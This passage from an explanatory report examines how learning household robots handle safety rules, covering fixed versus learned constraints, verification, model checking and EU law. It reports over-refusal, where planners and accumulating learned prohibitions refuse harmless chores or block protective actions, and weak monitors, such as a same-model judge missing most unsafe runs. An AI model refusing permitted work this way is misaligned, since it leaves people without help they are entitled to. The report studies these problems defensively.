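Broad rules cover more hazards but also block more useful work. In another of VIRF's test pictures, an adult guides a toddler's hands to cut vegetables with a knife, and the user asks the robot to tidy the kitchen. Under VIRF's rule, any child near a sharp object counts as in danger, so the robot refuses to tidy and alerts the adult. An alert may be reasonable, but a parent teaching a child to cook would soon get annoyed if the robot stopped work every time.

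VIRF's checker explains why it rejects a plan, which reduced the share of safe tasks the robot refused to 20.2%, from 33.0% with a checker that only rejected plans. The planner refused 16.5% even without any rules, so most of VIRF's over-refusal may come from the planner itself.

A fixed rule, like the cautious algorithm's list of requirements, can stop the robot from moving a towel that is already beside a lit burner. VIRF's published procedure checks for unsafe states after every step, including the first. If the first step is to find the towel, the kitchen is still unsafe afterwards, so the checker rejects the plan that would have removed the danger. An engineer could fix this by allowing any step that doesn't make an existing danger worse, but would have to anticipate the problem. A blanket rule to stay a metre away from the hob would also keep the robot from reaching the towel.

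Stopping a robot is not always safe. Tsai and colleagues point out that a robot that abandons a task may still be holding a hot drink. Any rule that can interrupt the robot therefore needs a safe way to end the action, such as putting the drink down where nobody will knock it over.

### Drift and mistakes

An update to a robot's vision software can disable a fixed rule. VIRF's rule about metal in microwaves works only if the vision software's labels match the terms in the rule. Wu and colleagues warn that a different vision model, or even a different prompt for the same model, might use a synonym that isn't in the rule. Vision software may also confuse glass with clear plastic, which melts at temperatures that some glass withstands. Locking the rules prevents updates from introducing such errors only if the manufacturer also repeats its safety tests whenever the vision software changes.

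The experts who approve the rules can also make mistakes. VIRF's reviewers rejected or edited almost half of the language model's drafts, so their review was necessary, but they also had many chances to miss an error. Where sources disagreed, the reviewers chose the most cautious version, which may be sensible for fire but adds to over-refusal. The sources mostly describe North American kitchens, and Wu and colleagues warn that a rule suited to one place may not suit another.

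An expert's mistake in a rule affects every robot sold with that rule, whereas a mistake that one robot learns from a bad sensor reading may affect only that robot. But the manufacturer knows exactly which rule it installed, so once somebody finds the expert's mistake, the manufacturer can correct it in every robot without first working out what each one has taught itself.

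## Combining fixed constraints with learned rules

A manufacturer can lock part of a robot's behaviour and let the robot learn the rest. The locked part determines how much damage the robot can do if it learns a wrong rule.

| What the robot learns | What stays fixed | If the robot learns something wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How to do its chores | Limits on position, movement and force | It can still do harm inside the limits |
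| How to deal with a hazard | Which situations count as hazards | It detects the hazard but may handle it badly |
| Extra prohibitions | The manufacturer's prohibitions | It refuses harmless work, or fails to act when it should |

### Learning inside fixed limits

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) let coding agents (language models that write and run programs) improve the skills of real robots. Each of eight stations had two robot arms, cameras, a computer and its own coding agent. The tasks included pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, inserting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie.

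With feedback from people, the coding agents first write the safety limits, a program that judges whether an attempt succeeded, and a routine that resets the scene. These parts are then frozen, and the agents work on their own, rewriting the robots' training code, running experiments and copying one another's best ideas. They have unrestricted internet access and nobody approves their commands, but they can't edit the frozen parts.

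The limits restrict the arm's positions and movements. An attempt that crosses a limit counts as a failure, and the robot resets the scene. The gripper also has a force cap, so it stalls on a misaligned pin instead of breaking something.

The agents reached 99% success on tasks such as pin insertion, with up to eight tries per run. Eight robots together took about 40 minutes to become nearly perfect at inserting pins, compared with more than an hour and a half for one robot. The agents could therefore still learn these tasks well under fixed limits. But the results measure success, speed and computing costs, not how much damage the limits prevented.

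On a workbench with nobody nearby, a bad program will usually just waste an attempt. In a kitchen, the same limits on workspace, speed and grip force would leave most hazards uncovered. For example, an arm can hold a towel in a flame without exceeding any of them, and resetting the scene won't undo the burn.

Position limits also have to allow for stopping. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot can be inside its position limit but moving too fast to stop before crossing it. An arm with speed v and braking rate a needs this distance to stop:

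v² / 2a

A robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² travels 10 cm before it stops. If it brakes only when it crosses a limit, that limit has to be at least 10 cm in front of whatever it protects.

### Fixed hazards and learned remedies

The system in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* has fixed rules about what is dangerous and learns how to remove the danger and continue the chore. GPT-4o turned the system's 20 safety principles into 20 rules, and a person spent about an hour checking them.

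Fourteen of the rules apply to an action the robot is about to take. For example, a dusty plate is harmless until the robot is about to put food on it. The other six describe lasting states, such as an open fridge, that the robot must correct before it finishes.

The rule about flammable things requires the robot to separate them from heat sources before the end of the task and, as written, applies even when the heat source is off. The robot would therefore move the tea towel away from a cold hob, and a family member could light the burner later without setting fire to the towel.

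At each step, the planner gives its next action and the one it intends to take after that. A separate vision model updates the scene graph. The system adds advice to the planner's prompt only when the graph and the intended action match a rule, or when the graph shows a lasting hazard. The advice is at most 200 words on how and when to deal with the hazard, along with an example of an earlier success.

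The system improves this advice in a loop:

1. **Test.** The robot does a chore, and the system keeps the scene graph from each step.
2. **Verify.** For every rule that came up, a program searches the graphs for the moment the hazard disappeared. This has to be before the risky action, or before the end of the chore for a lasting hazard. The program files the relevant steps as a success or a failure.
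3. **Write.** Once a rule has three successes or three failures on file, a language model rewrites its advice and the system clears the file.

In one example, the robot had to take a peach from the fridge and put it on a plate, which was dirty. The early advice was to close the fridge as soon as possible. The robot opened the fridge, closed it, wiped the plate and then had to open the fridge again. The revised advice was to take out everything needed before closing the door.

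The researchers tested the system on 150 tasks from IS-Bench, leaving out 11 that the simulator could not run reliably. The table shows the share of tasks that each planner completed while dealing with every hazard that came up. The middle column is for planners that received general safety tips and had to reason about safety at every step.

| Model | Planner alone | With safety tips | With Just-In-Time Memory |
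|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.4% | 30.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.2% | 33.3% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 31.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 45.3% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 25.8% | 46.0% | Not tested |

The memory also slightly raised the share of tasks the agents completed, safely or not, so they did not become safer by completing fewer tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B completed 71.3% of its tasks with the memory, but almost a third of those completed tasks still involved a hazard it had not dealt with. Each figure comes from a single run.

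The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the system, using Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Version | Completed safely |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.7% |
| Scene graph rebuilt from scratch at each step | 40.0% |
| Fixed principles without learned advice | 28.1% |
| Rules chosen by similarity to a description of the scene | 24.0% |
| Past examples without written advice | 21.3% |
| Planner alone | 18.4% |

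Telling the planner about the hazard produced only about a third of the improvement. The rest depended on advice about what to do.

A separate experiment measured how much of this came from practice. The agent practiced on 60 tasks, then attempted 90 others as a test. The planner alone completed 17.8% of the test tasks safely. With initial advice based on one safe run per rule, it completed 20.0% safely, and after practice, 42.2%. The initial advice lowered the share of tasks completed, safely or not, from 63.3% to 60.0%, because the agent made mistakes such as turning off a tap before the cup was full. After practice, this share rose to 64.4%. Experience made the agent better at handling hazards in these simulated homes, even though its list of hazards never changed.

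If the learned advice is wrong, the fixed rule still comes up the next time, and the failure caused by the bad advice can lead to better advice. This is safer than the cautious algorithm, in which one misreading could permanently delete the requirement that the burner be off. But the system only advises the planner, so a household would also need something to enforce the fixed rules.

The verification step is also weak because it uses the agent's own scene graph. Suppose the robot pushes the towel behind a saucepan, where it is still next to the flame, and the vision model records it as no longer near the hob. The program files this as a success, and the planner may receive it as an example to follow. If 5% of the filed successes are false, 14% of the batches of three contain at least one. Occasional errors may do little harm among correct examples, but if the camera can never see the towel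 behind the saucepan, the program would file the same mistake as a success every time.

The researchers acknowledge that errors in the graph make both the rules and the verification less reliable. Their IS-Bench scores don't have this problem because the benchmark checks the simulator's own record of the scene, but a home has no such record.

### Learned rules that can only restrict

A robot could also write its own prohibitions, as long as they can't override the manufacturer's. Let F be the set of actions that the fixed constraints allow in a given situation, and L the set that the learned rules forbid. The robot may then choose from:

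F \ L

The robot may take only actions that the fixed constraints allow and the learned rules do not forbid. However bad the learned rules are, they cannot permit anything that the fixed constraints forbid. This holds only if software outside the planner enforces the fixed constraints and the learner cannot edit them. It also does not correct mistakes in the fixed constraints. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) makes the general point that constraints cover hazards only as well as their rules, specification and connection to the robot allow.

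Restrictions learned from data can make a system safer. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a method for extracting constraints, such as stopping at red lights and keeping a minimum distance from other vehicles, from recorded behaviour. The constraints were used only to restrict policies that had not learned from them. In a simulated navigation test, this removed the least safe runs rather than shifting the average.

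But a robot with fewer options is not always safer, so a learned rule can cause harm even when the design only lets it add restrictions. Suppose a robot scorches its gripper on a pan and learns never to touch the hob while a burner is lit. Later, someone leaves a towel beside a lit burner. The fixed constraints would let the robot turn the burner off, but its learned rule forbids touching the hob, so the robot leaves the burner on and the towel catches fire.

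Extra restrictions can make a robot break a temporal logic rule that requires an action, such as eventually turning off a lit stove, because they may forbid that action. They don't have this effect on a rule such as "never pour liquid onto electronics", which the robot can obey by doing nothing.

Doing nothing may also be dangerous when something else is moving. *Active Constraints for Simultaneous Guidance and Safety in Handheld Micromanipulation* (2026) deals with a handheld robotic tool. A robot fixed in place can stay safe by not moving, but a handheld tool moves with the user's hand, so its controller has to predict that movement and compensate for it. If the tool's motors can't move far or fast enough to satisfy the safety constraints, the controller relaxes those constraints, because it can't relax the motors' physical limits.

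The manufacturer of a household robot must similarly decide which rule takes priority when rules conflict. It could list a few protective actions that learned rules may never block, such as turning off a burner, putting down a hot drink or backing away from a person. The fixed constraints would still apply to these actions, so the robot could not reach through a flame to get to the knob.

The action that replaces a blocked one may be worse, as with the detour around the vase. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that can replace a forbidden action with the permitted one that has the lowest estimated risk. Its proof shows that this does not increase the predicted risk on the next step, provided the estimates rank the actions correctly, but it doesn't cover delayed harm.

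### Restrictions that pile up

If learned rules can only add restrictions, the robot can never correct one that forbids too much. Suppose each rule wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless tasks, independently of the others. The share of harmless tasks blocked by k rules is:

1 − 0.995ᵏ

With 50 rules, the robot refuses 22% of harmless tasks, and with 200 rules, 63%. A robot that learned one rule a week would have 50 rules in about a year and 200 in about four. Real rules overlap, which would slow the increase but not reverse it. Stored refusals made agents less useful in a similar way.

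One remedy is to apply only the relevant rules. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a system that selects safety rules to suit the task and surroundings before the robot plans. The researchers acknowledge that the selection may include irrelevant rules or omit critical ones. Omitting a rule has the same effect as deleting it for that task, so a manufacturer should let the robot select only among its learned rules and always keep the fixed ones in force.

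### Why learners need exceptions

Another remedy is to let the robot narrow its rules. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can both narrow and widen safety rules. It starts with expert-written rules and records of agents' actions that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It uses inductive logic programming to find features that distinguish the dangers the rules missed from the harmless actions they blocked.

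The system adds a condition or an exception to a rule that blocks too much. If a rule misses something dangerous, the system removes a condition or adds another rule. In one example, a rule blocks all destructive file operations. The system adds an exception for temporary files, and then a new rule for a deletion command that the original rule missed.

Ma and colleagues tested the system on agents that run computer code and on simulated household robots from SafeAgentBench.

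| Agents | False alarms before | Missed dangers before | False alarms after | Missed dangers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 31 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Household | 0 | 35 | 4 | 3 |

The experts' rules for code were too strict, so a learner that could only add restrictions would have kept all 31 false alarms. The experts' household rules were too lenient, and most of the benefit there came from stricter rules.

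The household result is probably inflated. Ma and colleagues say they tested on separate data, but their percentages imply 52 unsafe runs, which is every unsafe household run they collected. The table therefore seems to include runs the system learned from. In another test, the system learned from 70% of the household tasks and was tested on the other 30%. It caught 89% of the unsafe runs, and 20% of its alarms were false.

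The way the system chooses edits is also risky for a household. It mainly tries to raise the F1 score, which combines correct alarms (TP), false alarms (FP) and missed dangers (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a set of rules catches all 20 dangers in the data and raises 10 false alarms. Its F1 score is 40/50, or 0.80. Adding an exception that removes five false alarms but misses one danger raises the score to 38/44, or 0.86. The system would select the new version even if the missed danger were a kitchen fire. To prevent this, a manufacturer would have to give missed dangers much more weight or reject any exception that misses a serious one.

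Exceptions don't have to weaken the fixed constraints. If E is the set of actions covered by exceptions to the learned rules, the robot may choose from:

F \ (L \ E)

This is still part of F, because the exceptions cancel only learned prohibitions. A robot could use them to correct its rule about never touching the hob, but not to permit something its manufacturer had forbidden. AutoSpec doesn't have this protection because it edits the experts' rules. A household version could edit only learned rules and send any proposal to loosen a fixed rule to someone outside the robot for approval.

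### Rules that predict and rules that prevent harm

A robot can also hold back a new rule until there is more evidence for it. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that treats each rule as a prediction that a certain action will have a certain result under a certain condition. At first, a new rule can influence the agent's plans only by prompting an experiment. It needs support from at least two episodes involving different objects before it can influence them in other ways. If a rule changes what the agent does and the action succeeds, that success doesn't count as independent support.

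In ALFWorld, the agent learned that it can cool an object in the fridge only if it is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. The rule came from a task with bread, and a later task with lettuce supported it. The agent then used the rule to cool a mug and finished the task in ten decisions. A version that could not use learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen and never recovered.

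Using learned rules raised the agent's success rate on 134 new tasks from 42.5% to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4. The agent also narrows, suspends or retires rules when later observations contradict them. In a simple grid world where the key to a door changed without warning, it solved 69.6% of held-out test episodes, compared with 1.3% without learned rules.

Testing a rule by its predictions is a good way to validate a rule about fridges, but it can fail badly for a rule about fires. Suppose one in 50 towels left beside a lit burner catches fire. The prediction "nothing will happen to the towel" has a 96% chance of being right twice in a row. The prediction "the towel will catch fire" would prevent fires if the robot acted on it, but it needs at least two fires before it gains authority, and about 49 of every 50 placements contradict it.

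As in the hot stove effect, obeying a prohibition also leaves the robot with no evidence about whether the prohibition is needed.

Wang and colleagues worked only in text-based environments and measured task success and prediction accuracy, not harm. They say that real settings with random effects would need statistical tests instead of a fixed number of confirmations, and that costly or irreversible experiments would need risk limits or human approval.

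A household robot should therefore adopt new prohibitions more readily than new exceptions. A prohibition against a serious hazard can take effect at once, provided it doesn't block a protective action, but an exception should wait for evidence that it is safe. The robot will refuse some harmless tasks until that evidence is available.

Testing whether a prohibition prevents harm requires comparing what happens with and without it. For the towel rule, testers could run the same simulated kitchens once with the rule and once without, with family members lighting burners at unexpected times, and count the burned towels and unfinished chores in each run.

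## Independent verification, and what law and standards require

Suppose a manufacturer tests its robot's towel rule in simulated kitchens. If its engineers think only of open flames, they may write a rule about flames, build a simulator in which only flames burn towels, and conclude that the rule works. The test cannot reveal the mistake because the simulator leaves out the same hazards as the rule.

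Independent verification means checking a system with people, data, sensors or methods that do not share its likely errors. No check is independent of a robot in every respect, so anyone who calls a check independent should say what it is independent of.

### Independent of what?

| What the robot and its checker share | A mistake both could make at the hob | A check that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
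| Author | An engineer forgets that metal stays hot after the burner goes off | A fire-safety specialist writes the test cases |
| Training data | Neither model has seen a new hob that shows "on" as a small symbol | Tests on hobs made after both models' training |
| Model | The model that planned the chore also judges it, and overlooks the towel twice | A logic program, or a person |
| Sensors | The camera can't see a pale gas flame | A sensor on the gas supply |
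| Commercial interest | A company with a launch date counts a slightly brown towel as harmless | An outside laboratory that set its criteria before the test |

If the flame doesn't show up in the camera image, a second vision program from another company will probably miss it too. The owner then has two reports that the burner is off and may trust the robot more, although the second report adds no information.

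Testers can measure how often two checks fail together by lighting the burner 1,000 times. If each check misses the flame 100 times, and both miss it on 60 of the same trials, the pair misses 6% of the time instead of the 1% expected from independent errors. A gas sensor would probably share fewer misses with the camera, because reflections and saucepans don't affect it.

In SENTINEL, the framework for testing household agents, Zhan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge an agent that ran on the same model. The judge labelled 95% of the safe runs correctly but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either calling them safe or blaming the wrong part. If a fifth of all runs were unsafe and the judge approved every one it missed, about 18% of the approved runs would be unsafe, compared with 20% without a judge. The shared model may be the cause, but the experiment had no second judge on a different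 model to test this.

### Model checking a set of rules

A model checker is a program that explores every state a described system can reach and looks for violations of a formula. It can test whether a robot's learned rules are enough to satisfy a fixed constraint.

Take a kitchen with two facts, where the towel is and whether the burner is on. Only the robot moves the towel, and only family members operate the burner. At the start, the towel is away from the hob and the burner is off. The constraint is:

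always not (the towel is beside the hob and the burner is on)

The robot might have learned either of these rules:

- **Rule A:** put the towel beside the hob only if the burner is off.
- **Rule B:** never put the towel beside the hob.

The kitchen has four possible states.

| Towel | Burner | Reachable under rule A | Reachable under rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away | Off | Yes (start) | Yes (start) |
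| Away | On | Yes | Yes |
| Beside the hob | Off | Yes | No |
| Beside the hob | On | Yes (violation) | No |

For rule A, the checker returns a counterexample in which the robot puts the towel down and somebody then lights the burner. Rule B satisfies the constraint in every state the kitchen can reach. But the proof is reliable only if the engineer described the kitchen accurately. If the description had left out the family, rule A would have passed too.

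A model checker can also find conflicting rules, such as a learned rule against touching a lit hob and a fixed constraint to turn off any burner the family has left on.

Each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so 100 facts give about 10³⁰ states. Model checkers can avoid listing them one by one, but Zhan and colleagues still consider a full check of a household agent infeasible in most cases. Camera images are hard to describe in logic, and nobody has a workable probability model of what a language model will output. Checking the rules alone is easier because a question about towels and burners may involve only a dozen facts.

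### Checking what a formula means

A formula can be consistent with all the others and still not mean what its author intended. Zhan and colleagues check for this mismatch by comparing an agent's formula with one written by experts. Two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same runs satisfy both. The software converts each formula and its negation into automata and searches for a run that satisfies one formula but not the other.

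Rule A and the constraint above are not equivalent by this test, because the counterexample run satisfies the rule but violates the constraint. The test is stricter than the similarity score that Cui and colleagues used for NEXUS.

The test needs a correct formula for comparison, and none exists for a rule that a robot has just written itself. The robot could instead show its owner a case where two interpretations of the rule give different answers, and ask, "May the towel stay here if someone lights the burner?" The owner could answer without knowing formal logic.

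### Understanding, planning and execution

SENTINEL tests whether an agent understands its safety rules, whether its plans follow them, and whether its executed actions do. Four experts wrote general templates, including one that forbids anything flammable next to a fire source that is on. Software then filled in the templates with the objects in each scene.

The first two tests used 91 long tasks in VirtualHome, with five plans per task. The third used 211 tasks in AI2-THOR, with five runs each. These are the results for the agents that took all three tests:

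| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plans that worked and were safe | Runs that worked and were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.7% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 76.3% | 15.2% |

The simulators and tasks differ, so execution alone may not explain the drop between plans and runs. But the two models that translated the rules best did worst when acting. Zhan and colleagues attribute many of the failures to controllers with no safety checks of their own and to details below the level of the plan, such as the coordinates an agent chooses. For example, a plan to put down a lit candle can look harmless, but the agent may choose a spot next to paper.

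Rules like the one about towels were among the hardest to translate. GPT-5, an older model, correctly translated 99.3% of rules about the order of events but only 36.7% of rules that forbid a state. Models translated conditional prohibitions, such as "no cloth here if the burner is on", less accurately than unconditional ones.

SENTINEL's execution test merges an agent's runs into a tree and checks every branch for violations. Five runs without a violation are weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a violation rate of up to 45%. Zhan and colleagues therefore present SENTINEL as a way to detect violations, not as a guarantee that there are none.

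The counterexamples also helped agents improve. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 revised its plans up to three times, using feedback from either SENTINEL or the language-model judge. Success rose by about the same amount with both (11.3% and 12.3%), but safety rose by 10.8% with SENTINEL and only 5.2% with the judge. In a demonstration with a real robot arm, the agent had to heat vegetables in a microwave that contained an aluminium can. It failed to deal with the metal in any of the three rounds when it used the judge's feedback, but its second plan removed the metal first when it used SENTINEL's.

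SENTINEL had an advantage that a home wouldn't offer, because it read the true state of the room from the simulator.

### Testing the enforcement separately

If the software that enforces the rules is separate from the agent, an outside laboratory can test it without the agent. For example, the laboratory could connect the enforcement software to a deliberately reckless planner and count the dangerous commands that get through. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate enforcement layer that checks each action beforehand, monitors it while it runs, and can stop it, start a recovery or hand control to a person.

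In 1,000 randomised simulated trials, the layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, it reduced how often the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2% of cases. Simpler filters were just as good at blocking actions beforehand, but they detected no violations once an action had begun, whereas the layer detected 61.3%.

This is useful evidence for monitoring throughout an action, but the figures are far too low for a household to rely on the layer alone. Qin and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

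### Safety cases for robots that change

Engineers bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence, so an assessor can see which part of the argument fails if a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong. A safety case for the hob might start from the claim that the risk of the robot causing a kitchen fire is acceptably low, and support it as follows:

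| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Software blocks any plan that leaves cloth beside the hob | Model checking, and tests with a reckless planner |
| The robot recognises cloth and hobs reliably | Labelled images from homes that took no part in training |
| An automatic cut-off turns off an unattended burner | Tests of the cut-off |
| Nothing the robot learns can weaken the other three | An inspection of what the learning software can edit |

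The last claim causes the difficulty. If the robot may rewrite the rule about cloth, the system the assessor examined might no longer exist a week later. Even a small chance that the new version is worse can outweigh years of harmless operation by the old one.

A manufacturer could freeze the rules between releases while the robot keeps recording its experience. The safety case then stays valid as long as the homes remain similar to those it describes, but the robot cannot adapt until the next release.

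Alternatively, an assessor could approve a range of changes in advance. The robot might be allowed to add or narrow its own prohibitions, but not to loosen a fixed constraint or block a protective action such as turning off a burner. The assessor then has to check that the software enforces these limits and that the robot can always reach a safe state, whatever rules it learns. These checks cover thousands of possible rule sets at once. They don't show that every learned rule is sensible, and the robot may still choose a dangerous alternative to an action it has forbidden itself.

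The third option is to check each change before it takes effect. Twenty computers could simulate 2,000 one-minute chores in under two hours, but even if the robot did no harm in any of them, that would only show that it does harm on at most about 1 chore in 670. Suppose 2% of new rules are harmful and the check catches nine out of ten. A robot that learns a rule every week then has a 10% chance of adopting at least one harmful rule in a year. A thousand robots learning separately would adopt about 100 harmful rules between them in that time.

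For a household robot, an approved range of changes seems the best of the three options, with a separate check for any change outside it. Freezing everything would prevent useful learning about chores, and checking every change would miss too many mistakes when thousands of robots are learning.

### Slow checks and unusual homes

One objection to outside verification is that it is slow and may miss what matters in a particular home. For example, a robot might have twice seen a cat jump onto the worktop and turn on the hob by stepping on its touch controls. A laboratory might test a hundred kitchens without considering that possibility.

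Within an approved range, the robot could forbid itself to leave anything flammable beside the hob without waiting for the laboratory. The laboratory only needs to have established beforehand that such a prohibition can't block a protective action, which it can do without knowing about the cat. The owner can also confirm facts about the home that no outsider would know, but an owner who has always left towels beside the hob may wrongly confirm that this is safe.

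Delays matter more when the robot needs permission to do something. If it wrongly refuses to carry a hot-water bottle to someone who is ill, a two-week review could cause harm. A manufacturer would need a faster process for such cases, in which a person can approve a single action without changing the rule.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, directly addresses machines that generate their own rules. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027.

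Manufacturers must set the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment. After that, "no modifications are allowed to the settings or rules generated by the machinery" or by its operators, including while the machine is learning, if the modifications could lead to hazardous situations. A later passage requires manufacturers to prevent "modifications to the settings or rules, generated by the machinery", under the same condition. Because of the added comma, this passage seems to restrict changes that the machine makes to any rule, while the first seems to protect rules that the machine generated. Both would cover a robot that deletes "burner off" from a list it has learned.

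The regulation therefore allows robots to learn but bans dangerous changes to their rules. A robot may learn which shelf the cups belong on. It may also learn new prohibitions, unless they could create a danger. For example, a rule against ever touching a lit hob might do so. A hazard is a potential source of injury or damage to health, so a change that could only cause vases to break falls outside the ban unless the broken glass could hurt someone.

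Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with some autonomy have to meet further requirements:

- They must not act beyond their defined task and movement space.
- Their software-based safety systems must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer has to make sure are kept for a year.
- It must be possible to correct them at all times.

The manufacturer must also assess hazards it can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve. This resembles approving a range of changes in advance. The regulation requires a five-year log of interventions and new versions of the safety software. But the log is only for demonstrating conformity when an authority asks for it, so this provision doesn't entitle a family to see it after a fire.

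#### What needs an outside assessment

For most machinery, manufacturers assess their own products. Annex I of the regulation lists exceptions, including safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. For these, the manufacturer has to involve a notified body, an organisation officially authorised to assess products, in one of three procedures:

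| Procedure | What the notified body assesses | Difficulty with a robot that learns |
|---|---|---|
| Type examination | The design, usually with a specimen | Robots may stop matching the specimen as they learn |
| Full quality assurance | The manufacturer's system for design, production and testing | The assessment depends on how well that system controls later learning |
| Unit verification | An individual machine | The robot may change after the assessment |

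When a machine has such a system built in, the requirement covers only that system. If fixed constraints provide all the protection and the robot learns only how to do chores, the manufacturer can usually assess the robot without an outside body. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned rules out of their safety functions, which is probably good for households. But the memory that made the Harbin agents less safe had no safety function, so a robot with the same problem might never need an outside assessment of its memory.

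The regulation defines neither "self-evolving behaviour" nor "machine learning approaches". A robot that writes new rules into its memory changes its behaviour even if its network weights stay fixed, so it arguably qualifies, though a manufacturer might dispute this.

Learning a rule is also unlikely to count as a "substantial modification", which would trigger a new assessment. That term covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that require certain additional protective measures. A manufacturer that sells a learning robot has planned for it to learn. Owners who substantially modify their own robots for private use don't take on a manufacturer's duties.

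#### Which robots fall outside

The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under the EU's laws on low-voltage electrical equipment or radio equipment. A home robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so it is excluded if it is a "household appliance", another term the regulation doesn't define. A robot vacuum cleaner almost certainly is one, but a humanoid that cooks, lifts and carries could be classed either way. The most explicit European requirements for machine-generated rules may therefore not apply to some home robots.

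An excluded robot is still subject to other product law. For example, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation lists a consumer product's learning functions among the factors for assessing its safety, but has no equivalent of the detailed passage on changing rules.

The Machinery Regulation also excludes machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories and those built for military or police use. Shops may keep selling robots that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027.

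### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

For high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. A robot has such a feedback loop if it misreads a burner, records placing an object on it as harmless, and then plans from that record.

Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment don't count as substantial. This is the clearest legal example of approving a range of changes in advance.

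The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed when and where these provisions apply. The high-risk provisions now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standards.

*What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) describes how the European Parliament tried to exempt several kinds of regulated product, arguing that a second layer of oversight would duplicate existing law. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, explains that the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery, under an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write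 corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

Article 15 is a technical requirement, so the Commission's text will probably include something like it. Article 43 concerns procedure, and the Machinery Regulation has its own provisions for that. A home robot that counts as radio equipment rather than machinery might still come under the AI Act directly, but only if its AI is a safety component and the law on radio equipment requires an outside assessment.

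Critics object to the delay. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* points out that the AI Act's duties, such as those on data governance and quality management, no longer bind makers of AI safety components for machinery, and that the replacement may not arrive until August 2028. The article's claim that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations goes too far, since the regulation's passages on self-evolving behaviour apply from January 2027. But those passages barely cover the quality of the data a robot learns from. In the meantime, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), manufacturers have to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, on the state of science and technology.

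The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, automation or user assistance don't count. A manufacturer could therefore describe "keep the towel off the hob" as a tidiness feature, even if the family relies on it to prevent a fire.

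### Standards, the United States and China

Technical standards turn general legal requirements into tests and design rules. In the EU, a machine that meets an officially recognised standard is presumed to satisfy the legal requirements that the standard covers.

ISO 13482 is the main international standard for robots in the home. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, and the revision widens the scope to service robots generally. A dedicated standard for humanoids is expected by mid-2028, so manufacturers that sell home humanoids before then will have to rely on standards written mainly for other machines.

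In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission generally does not approve products before sale. Companies have to report defects that could create a substantial hazard, and the agency can seek a recall. No federal requirement appears to specifically address safety rules that a household robot writes for itself. For medical devices, US law allows the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new approval for each change within the plan. Household robots don't normally count as medical devices, but a similar arrangement could work for them.

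China adopted the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 as a national standard, GB/T 36530, in 2018. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory.
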